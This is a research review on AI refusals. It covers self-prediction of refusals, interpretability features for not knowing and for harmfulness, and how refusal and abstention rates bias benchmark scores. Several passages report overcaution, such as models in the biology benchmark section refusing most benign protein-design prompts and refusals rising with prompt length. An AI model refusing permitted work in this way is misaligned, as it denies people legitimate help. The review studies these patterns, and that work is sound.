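The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the model predicts refusal equally often whether or not it goes on to refuse. A negative c means the model leans towards predicting refusal, and a positive c means it leans towards predicting compliance.

A model with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. A model with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.17 has almost the same d′, 3.28, but its c is −0.69. The second model separates the outcomes about as well as the first by this measure, but it raises false alarms much more often.

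| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Accuracy at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 76.3% |

Llama had about the same sensitivity as Sonnet 4.5 but was wrong about a fifth of the time, because it predicted refusal far too often. The size of this bias is uncertain, because Llama's d′ and c imply a false alarm rate of about 22%, but 31% of its predictions were wrong on requests it almost always answered.

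High accuracy is easier to reach than it looks. Sonnet 4's error counts and false alarm rate imply that it answered about 660 of its 900 prompts, so always predicting that it would answer would have been right about 73% of the time. Many requests were also so clearly safe or harmful that someone unfamiliar with the model could have guessed whether it would refuse.

The models' predictions were much less accurate for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Accuracy on these requests was 75% to 79% for the two Claude models, 66% to 69% for GPT-5.2 and 56% to 67% for Llama. Each request had three wordings and one reply to each, so a model that made the same prediction for all three could be right at most two times out of three. The Claude models did only slightly better than that, and Llama did no better.

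Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models rarely face a truly ambiguous request. The design can't support this conclusion, because three replies per request normally give a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a request that a model refuses half the time can't fall in that range. Larsen's copyright requests suggest that requests like this exist.

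### What stated confidence adds

Stated confidence helped identify mistakes for some models but not others. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence rating, 5, to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of them, which implies an accuracy of about 80% on the rest. GPT-5.2 was hardly more accurate on predictions it rated 5 than overall, and it gave that rating to 80% of its errors. Llama was less accurate when it was most confident. It was right on 76.3% of its most confident predictions and, by the same arithmetic, on about 94% of the others.

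The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline one part of a request and help with another, so a yes-or-no prediction doesn't fit their behaviour well.

A model could predict its refusals correctly without inspecting its own decision process, by judging how harmful a request seems and assuming that it refuses harmful requests. Some results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times but wrongly predicted compliance only 3 times. Its error rate was 20.7% on requests that Gondil rated "likely harmful", compared with 9.0% on borderline ones, which models almost always answered. The harm rating that models gave with their predictions was the strongest predictor of errors, though the correlation was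 only 0.27.

Testing whether a model has special access to its own behaviour requires comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews such experiments and concludes that models predict themselves better than other models do. It attributes this to privileged access to their own learned concepts, but finds no proof that they are explicitly aware of how they process a request. In one of the earlier experiments, models did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would apply.

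Gondil's method measures a model's prediction of its own behaviour, and this prediction is least reliable when the behaviour is least certain. The method doesn't measure whether a refusal is right. The experiment covered sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how well these models can predict when they will abstain because they lack knowledge.

### Features for not knowing

To find out why a model refuses, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes for each token. Some patterns in these numbers, called features or directions, correspond to recognizable concepts. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see whether the reply changes. This can show that the feature influences refusals, which a correlation alone can't show.

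In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. A group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" promoted this reply. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

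Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it output words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". These features therefore influence whether the model abstains, at least on the prompts tested.

Activating the features for unknown names unexpectedly didn't make the model abstain on the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

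The suppressing features seem to respond to familiarity, even when the model doesn't know the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, and the model abstained when the researchers substantially weakened them. Recognizing the name had apparently been enough to suppress the default refusal.

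Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features were active almost only on known subjects, and others almost only on unknown ones.

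In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the feature for unknown subjects made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about subjects it didn't know. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the feature for known subjects reduced refusals slightly and sometimes led the model to invent facts. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

The researchers found these features in the base model, but intervening on them changed refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to a distinction the model had already learned. The model normally retrieves facts about a subject through later layers' attention to the subject's name, and the feature for unknown subjects also reduced this attention. The feature may therefore both prompt the model to abstain and help prevent it from recalling an answer.

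Ferrando and colleagues then looked at questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, answered instead of refusing. One feature associated with undisclosed or unknown information separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a subject, it tended towards "yes" even for subjects it did not know.

### A model that answers by default

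Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions that covered well-known facts, obscure facts and facts from after the model's training data ended. The model refused 147 questions, all from the last group. It refused none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to have depended more on a recent date in the question than on missing knowledge.

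In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found features that marked refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. The model apparently tries to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 abstain by default and answer only when there is a sign of familiarity. If so, the absence of a refusal is weaker evidence of knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B than in the other two models. Kazei suggests that post-training determines a model's default.

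The interventions also showed that a reply can open like a refusal without ending as one. Kazei strengthened the refusal direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At the highest strength, every reply opened with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% ended as refusals. Making the model start with such words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. On questions that the model had originally answered correctly, it still gave the right answer about half the time after a refusal-like opening.

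Kazei also weakened the direction on 30 questions that the model had refused. Most of the replies became wrong answers, and at most two became right. This suggests that the model didn't know most of those answers, even if the date had triggered the refusals. In the WMDP experiment, by contrast, policy refusals had little to do with what Llama 3.1 8B knew.

In Kazei's experiment, a classifier trained on the model's activations from before the first token appeared could separate coming refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94. But much of this can be predicted from the dates and topics in the question. A better measure of what the activations added is the difference in accuracy between the classifier and the best method using only the question, which was 7.4 percentage points in the classifier's favor.

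### Harmfulness and refusal

Policy refusals raise the separate question of whether a model that refuses a request also represents it as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second.

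Zhao and colleagues tested this difference by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If the refusal direction had also represented harmfulness, strengthening it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly" too.

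The result is direct evidence that these models can be likely to refuse a request without representing it as harmful. It doesn't measure a model's certainty as a calibrated probability, because the positions of activations have no natural scale from 0 to 1. The refusal direction may also make "No" more likely whatever the question, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' view that this direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal.

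Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to use different features for harmful requests than for unfamiliar names. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic gas when mixed, and it refused. More generally, features for specific dangers fed into broader features for harmful requests, which promoted a refusal.

### Shared and separate causes

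The processes that lead a model to refuse for lack of knowledge and for safety overlap. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had one request that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. They tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and three of the models had extra training in both kinds of refusal.

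For safety refusals and knowledge refusals, the researchers measured the direction in which activations differed between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the directions were most alike, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The reason for refusing showed most clearly in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

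Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B among the directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm.

Differences in design may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused, so both of their directions also contain whatever models about to refuse have in common. Itai and colleagues used prompts that a model ought to decline, whether or not it did. They also took each direction from the layer where it had the most effect, and comparing directions from different layers may lower their similarity. Even so, changing one direction often changed other kinds of refusal. In one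 example, weakening the direction for harmful requests led the model to invent an actress for a fictional role it had not recognized before.

An intervention that increases refusals doesn't by itself show why the model refused. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of requests, including unsafe, incomplete and unsupported ones. In Gemma 2 9B, many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. A feature is therefore better evidence of the reason for a refusal if it also responds when that reason is present in new prompts, as Ferrando and colleagues'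 features did with songs released after the models were trained.

### Access, cost and sources of error

| Evidence | Access needed | Cost | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Replies | Many replies per request, each with a label | Too few runs, judge errors, a different wording or temperature |
| Self-prediction | Replies | One extra reply per request | Bias towards one prediction, mixed behaviour near the boundary, uninformative confidence |
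| Internal features | Activations, usually from downloadable weights | High to find and test a feature, low to read it afterwards | Features that track familiarity or wording, poor transfer to other models |

Repeated sampling is the most direct measure of whether a model will refuse, but precise estimates take many runs. If the refusal probability is near 0.5, estimating it with 95% confidence takes about 385 runs per request for a margin of 5 percentage points, or about 96 for a margin of 10. At 385 runs each, Larsen's 876 requests would require about 337,000 replies per model, compared with the 17,520 that Larsen collected. Sampling also works for abstentions, and researchers have used it to check the Refusal Index, which scores refusals and errors together.

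Self-prediction takes far less compute, but a developer first has to check it against real refusals from the same model. Sending Sonnet 4.5's low-confidence predictions to a person would catch many of its mistakes, but doing the same for Llama 3.1 405B would leave predictions that are less accurate on average.

Once researchers have found a feature, they can measure it before the model writes anything. Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to build a detector from a model's activations. But apart from Anthropic's work on its own model, nearly all the interventions described here used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers can count refusals by models that companies serve only online, but they can't use this method to find out what caused them.

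## Whether refusal rates show how hard a benchmark is

A model's refusal rate on a benchmark is the share of questions it declines. A high rate can look like evidence that the benchmark is hard, because models should decline questions they can't answer. If a model declines 60% of one test and 10% of another, the first test seems to contain more questions it can't answer.

It takes several unstated assumptions to infer that one benchmark is harder than another because a model refuses more of its questions. The refusals must come from uncertainty, although a model can also decline a question because of a safety rule or copyright. They must correspond to the questions the model would get wrong, and the model's confidence threshold for answering must be the same on both benchmarks. Comparing two models also requires assuming that they share this threshold. Finally, the grader must not count badly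 formatted answers as refusals.

### A threshold for answering

Even if every refusal is an abstention, the refusal rate depends on how confident the model must be before it answers. Suppose a model's confidence on each question equals its chance of being right, and it answers only when that confidence exceeds a threshold, t. A test has ten questions, on which the model's confidence is 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If the model answers all ten, it gets five right on average.

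| Threshold t | Questions declined | Expected right answers | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.80 out of 8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 out of 5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.80 out of 2 | 90% |

The refusal rate rises from 20% to 80%, although the questions and the model's knowledge are the same in all three rows. The error rate on answered questions falls from 40% to 10%, because a more cautious model answers only the questions that are easiest for it. That error rate therefore understates how hard the whole test is.

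Keeping the threshold fixed helps, but the refusal rate still depends only on how many questions fall below it, not on how far below they are. For example, suppose a model with a threshold of 0.5 takes two tests of ten questions. Its confidence is 0.45 on every question in test A. In test B, it is 0.05 on four questions and 0.55 on six. The model declines all of test A but only four questions in test B. If it had to answer everything, it would get an average of 4.5 right on test A and 3.5 on test B, so test B is harder even though it has fewer refusals.

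### How scoring and training set the threshold

A model's best threshold depends on how the test treats wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalties for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.25, 1 and 4 points. (For a threshold of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3. The paper lists 2, which belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

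When wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so guessing always beats declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. A model that had learned to maximise its score on that benchmark would answer every question, however hard the questions were for it.

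Some human exams, including the American SAT in earlier years, have penalized wrong answers and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same by stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. This would make refusal rates more informative, because if a calibrated model followed the instruction at t = 0.5, its refusal rate would be the share of questions on which it had no better than an even chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would follow such an instruction.

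Developers can also move the threshold during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns r. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, so it should answer when p is greater than r, which makes r the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting a reward of this kind directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A developer could therefore release two versions of a model with similar knowledge but very different refusal rates.

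### Omitted answers in test theory

Exam designers have long faced a similar problem when candidates skip questions. Statisticians say that data are missing at random if, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Skipped answers usually fail this condition, because candidates tend to skip questions they would have got wrong.

In the ten-question example with a threshold of 0.5, the model gets 75% of the answered questions right and would get 25% of the declined ones right. Ignoring the declined questions gives an accuracy of 75%, and marking them all wrong gives 37.5%. If the model answered every question, its accuracy would be 50%.

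Policy refusals can have little to do with what a model knows. This was true of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals in the WMDP experiment on hazardous knowledge. Ignoring such refusals causes little bias, but marking them wrong greatly understates what the model knows. An evaluator therefore needs to know why a model declined before deciding how to count the refusal.

### Obscure facts

The best evidence that refusals can track difficulty comes from tests of factual knowledge. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, with equal numbers of pages from ten bands ranging from obscure to prominent. They measured prominence by each page's position in the network of links, a rough guide to how often its content appears in training data. Their automatic judge counted a reply as a refusal only if it cited a lack of knowledge or access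 to information, or uncertainty, so nearly all of these refusals should be abstentions.

Llama and Claude models declined more often on the most obscure topics. This was especially clear for Llama 3.1 405B, whose error rate on the questions it answered stayed roughly constant across the bands, while the share of all questions it got right rose with topic prominence. Because the extra difficulty of obscure topics led almost entirely to refusals, its refusal rate ranks the bands by difficulty better than its error rate on answered questions does. GPT-4o rarely declined and instead gave more wrong answers on obscure topics.

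Comparisons between models are much less informative, as a selection from the 13 models shows.

| Model | Declined | Wrong, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% |
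| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 24.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both gave few right answers, so the questions were hard for both, yet one declined six times as often as the other. The newer of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models declined less, gave more right answers overall and was wrong more often when it answered, as would be expected if it had a lower threshold for answering. Across all 13 models, those that declined more tended to have lower error rates on the questions they answered (correlation −0.62). Higher thresholds would produce this pattern, though differences in knowledge also affect the correlation.

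The evidence therefore supports using refusal rates to compare how hard groups of similar questions are for one model, if the model declines often enough and does so because it lacks knowledge. Average log-probability has a similar limit, since it is more reliable for ranking questions within one test than for comparing different kinds of task.

### How often current models guess

Recent models vary just as widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

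hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly. Bang and colleagues use the same name for the share of wrong answers among attempted questions. GPT-4o's results in the table above give a rate of 45% by their definition and 91% by Artificial Analysis's.

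In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on the test, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly but had rates of 4% and 50%, the first would decline or only partly answer 38% of the test and the second 20%. The test would still be equally hard for both, in that they knew the same number of answers.

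The firm's net score ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one and declining carries no penalty, so a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the formula by Kalai and colleagues. When it introduced the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) justified this design by arguing that marking without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question.

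In the published figures, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered 37%. Carbon gave 9 percentage points fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but its share of declined or partial answers was about 27 points higher, so most of that 27-point difference must come from a greater willingness to decline.

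Refusals can also become more common as a model learns more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54%, for example, the share of questions declined or partly answered would have risen from 4% to about 23%. Someone who used that share to measure difficulty would conclude that the test had become far harder, even though the newer model answered more questions correctly.

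Google's models had earlier moved the other way. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than earlier models but had the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It must therefore have declined or partly answered a smaller share of the test than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

A model doesn't need to be highly capable to decline reliably. In September 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an older version of the test.

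### Refusals over copyright

Models can also decline one group of questions in a test for reasons that don't apply to the rest. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, divided equally between spatial reasoning, precise calculation, word lookup and facts the models could not know. Each model had to choose a letter and state the probability that its choice was right. A typical word-lookup question asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and one of the unknowable questions asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given date.

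Difficulty does not seem to explain the refusals, because most were on word-lookup questions, which were easier than the unknowable ones. A volunteer with internet access got 56% of the word-lookup questions right, but only 28% of the unknowable ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In most of the word-lookup refusals, the models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. On the unknowable questions, they typically picked a letter and gave a probability of about 25%.

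The prompt partly explains this result. It let a model express doubt without declining, so a model that might have said "I don't know" elsewhere could answer with a low probability. Claude and Gemini 3 models hardly ever declined, whereas GPT-5 Nano declined 18.7% of the time. The researchers also counted every reply without a readable letter as a refusal, so some recorded refusals may have been formatting failures.

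Removing the word-lookup questions would probably cut the refusal rate sharply, but the test would still include the category that the human tester found hardest. The overall refusal rate therefore reflects the mix of questions and how each model treats copyright more than it reflects how hard the test is.

### Refusals on matched biology prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the task constant. It uses 47 sets of three prompts about protein design and related computation, and only the biological target changes within a set. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. The researchers call these versions benign, borderline and dual-use (work that could serve both research and harm). They gave each prompt to 19 models five times.

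*RefusalBench*, which is run by the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, also includes 15 separate prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. The company has since added more models to the benchmark's results page. Nine models refuse at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3% to 91%.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
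| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% |

Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 both refused every dangerous prompt in all five runs, but they responded to ordinary research questions in almost opposite ways. A lack of ability is unlikely to explain these refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use ones, although the tasks had the same form. Its successor, Opus 4.7, refused more than twice as many benign prompts. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% were in the safety-policy category, and all of their refusals of dangerous prompts came from a filter outside the model.

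The wording of the system prompt also had a large effect on refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative system prompts with five of the models on 36 of the biology prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Changing the system prompt doesn't change the research question, so most of this variation can't reflect the question's difficulty.

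Refusal rates also vary with the definition of a refusal. Across all the models, 30.2% of replies declined the task directly or deflected it. The figure rises to 47.3% if replies that failed to respond or helped only in part are included. Published refusal rates for the same replies could therefore differ by 17 percentage points.

### Longer prompts

Models may decline more often when a question comes with a longer document. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with an invented encyclopedia of solar systems, guilds and creatures. None of its facts could have appeared in training data, so the models had to find them in the prompt. One kind of question asked whether a false statement was right, such as a wrong diameter for a star, and the model should have corrected it. The table shows how often each model declined to answer these questions, by the approximate length of the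 document in tokens. Eliav tested three of the models only up to 128,000 tokens because of their smaller context windows.

| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
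| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

Each text length used different questions, so harder questions could have caused some of the increase in refusals. To check this, Eliav also repeated 20 questions from the shortest text, unchanged, at every greater length, and refusals still rose.

It is less clear whether a longer text makes the questions harder or just makes the model more cautious. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of direct questions about single facts correctly. Haiku could therefore find facts in a text of that length, yet it declined 70% of the questions that contained false statements. This suggests caution, although correcting a false statement also requires comparing it with the text. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku's accuracy on direct questions averaged 73% across four document formats, so a text of that length did make questions harder for it.

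Eliav suggests that models may have learned to decline when they are uncertain because their training penalised confident errors. Testing this would require asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions, which Eliav didn't do. A more direct test of difficulty would be to have Haiku answer the questions it declined. If it corrected nearly all the false statements, that would mean it was too cautious when it refused at 64,000 tokens.

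A model's refusal rate can rise and then fall as tasks get harder for it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on tasks with several steps, adding random tokens after each task description to lengthen the prompt without changing the request. As this padding grew to 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, while its performance on comparable harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. With 800,000 tokens of padding, its performance fell further, but its refusal rate also fell.

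The results for Grok 4 Fast contradict the simple interpretation more strongly. Its performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, yet it refused harmful tasks less often. The paper's abstract reports that the refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, but its results section reports that the rate halved.

The requests were harmful, so a model that can no longer follow the task may also fail to identify a request it should refuse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals in other models. They also accessed most of the models through an intermediary service, whose own filters might have contributed to the refusals.

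### How the treatment of refusals changes scores

A benchmark's designers have to decide how to score the questions a model declines to answer. They can mark refusals as wrong, leave them out, or give them no points while penalising errors. Bang and colleagues' results for two models show how much this choice matters.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 31.6% | 52.6% |
| Wrong | 11.6% | 43.3% |
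| Declined | 56.8% | 4.1% |
| Accuracy with refusals marked wrong | 31.6% | 52.6% |
| Accuracy with refusals left out | 73.2% | 54.9% |
| Right minus wrong | 20.0 | 9.3 |

GPT-4o leads by 21 percentage points when refusals count as errors, and Llama leads by 18 when refusals are excluded. The two models tie when the penalty for each wrong answer is about 0.66 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.40. GPT-4o is therefore the better choice for someone who would accept answers with a 30% chance of being right, and Llama is better for someone who wants at least an even chance.

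Llama gets 68% of the 5,000 questions "wrong" by the first method and 27% by the second. A report that gives only one of these figures, without the refusal rate, can make the test look hard or fairly easy.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose another method. They replaced each refusal with a random letter and a stated confidence of 25%, because they expected models to decline difficult questions and thought that leaving these out would flatter the models that declined most. Their measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. A random letter has one chance in four of being right, which gives an expected score of

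0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

The best models averaged 0.103, so a refusal normally worsens their score. Five of the 15 models averaged more than 0.1875, so under this rule they could improve by refusing more often. The rule also scores a copyright refusal as if the model had no idea of the answer.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks for reasons other than a plain refusal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (November 2026) reported results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Claude Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. OpenAI reported a 5.5-point lead. If Fable 5.2 had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its average over all 122 could have been anywhere from 46% to 54%, depending on its scores on the other nine.

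The uncertainty is much greater for Llama 3.1 405B, which declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions. If it had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 31.6% to 88.4%. To match GPT-4o's 52.6%, it would have to get about 37% of the declined questions right. It was right on 73% of those it answered, but the declined ones were probably harder, so we can't tell from the published figures which model could answer more questions correctly. Finding out would require making Llama answer the questions it declined.

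## Scoring refusals and errors together: the Refusal Index

Judging whether a model declines the right questions requires knowing how accurately it would have answered them. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B, which answered questions from retrieved documents and could abstain. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, the model got 10.94% right, compared with 53.84% of those it had chosen to answer. It had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's policy refusals in the WMDP experiment did not show this pattern.

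### Scores from a single run

Many evaluators combine right answers and refusals into one score without this information. Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and r the share it refuses. Its accuracy on attempted questions is c/(1 − r). SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, uses an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of c and the accuracy on attempted questions:

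F = 2c / (2 − r)

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each refuses 300, answers 420 correctly and gets 280 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 60% on attempted questions and an F-score of 0.49. The evaluator then makes each model answer the 300 questions it refused, and model A gets 60 right while model B gets 180 right. Model A is much less accurate on the questions it refused (20%) than on the others (60%). Model B is equally accurate on both, so its refusals were no better than random at picking out questions it would get wrong. Accuracy on attempted questions and F-score can't distinguish the two models because they don't use the forced answers.

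### Two passes over the questions

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the Refusal Index as Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if ranking the questions by either probability gives the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. If a model becomes more likely to refuse every question but neither order changes, its index stays the same.

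Measuring these probabilities directly would take many runs per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first, the prompt lets the model return "UNANSWERED". In the second, the model gets only the questions it refused, with an instruction to always answer and ten worked examples that all contain answers. For model A, the two passes take 1,300 replies, while sampling every question 100 times would take 100,000.

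The results form a two-by-two table. Here are model A's, with the numbers expected if refusals and errors were unrelated in brackets.

| | Refused at first | Answered at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 240 (156) | 280 (364) | 520 |
| Right | 60 (144) | 420 (336) | 480 |

The model gets 52% of all questions wrong, so random refusals would include about 156 of those errors. Model A's include 240.

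### From the table to a correlation

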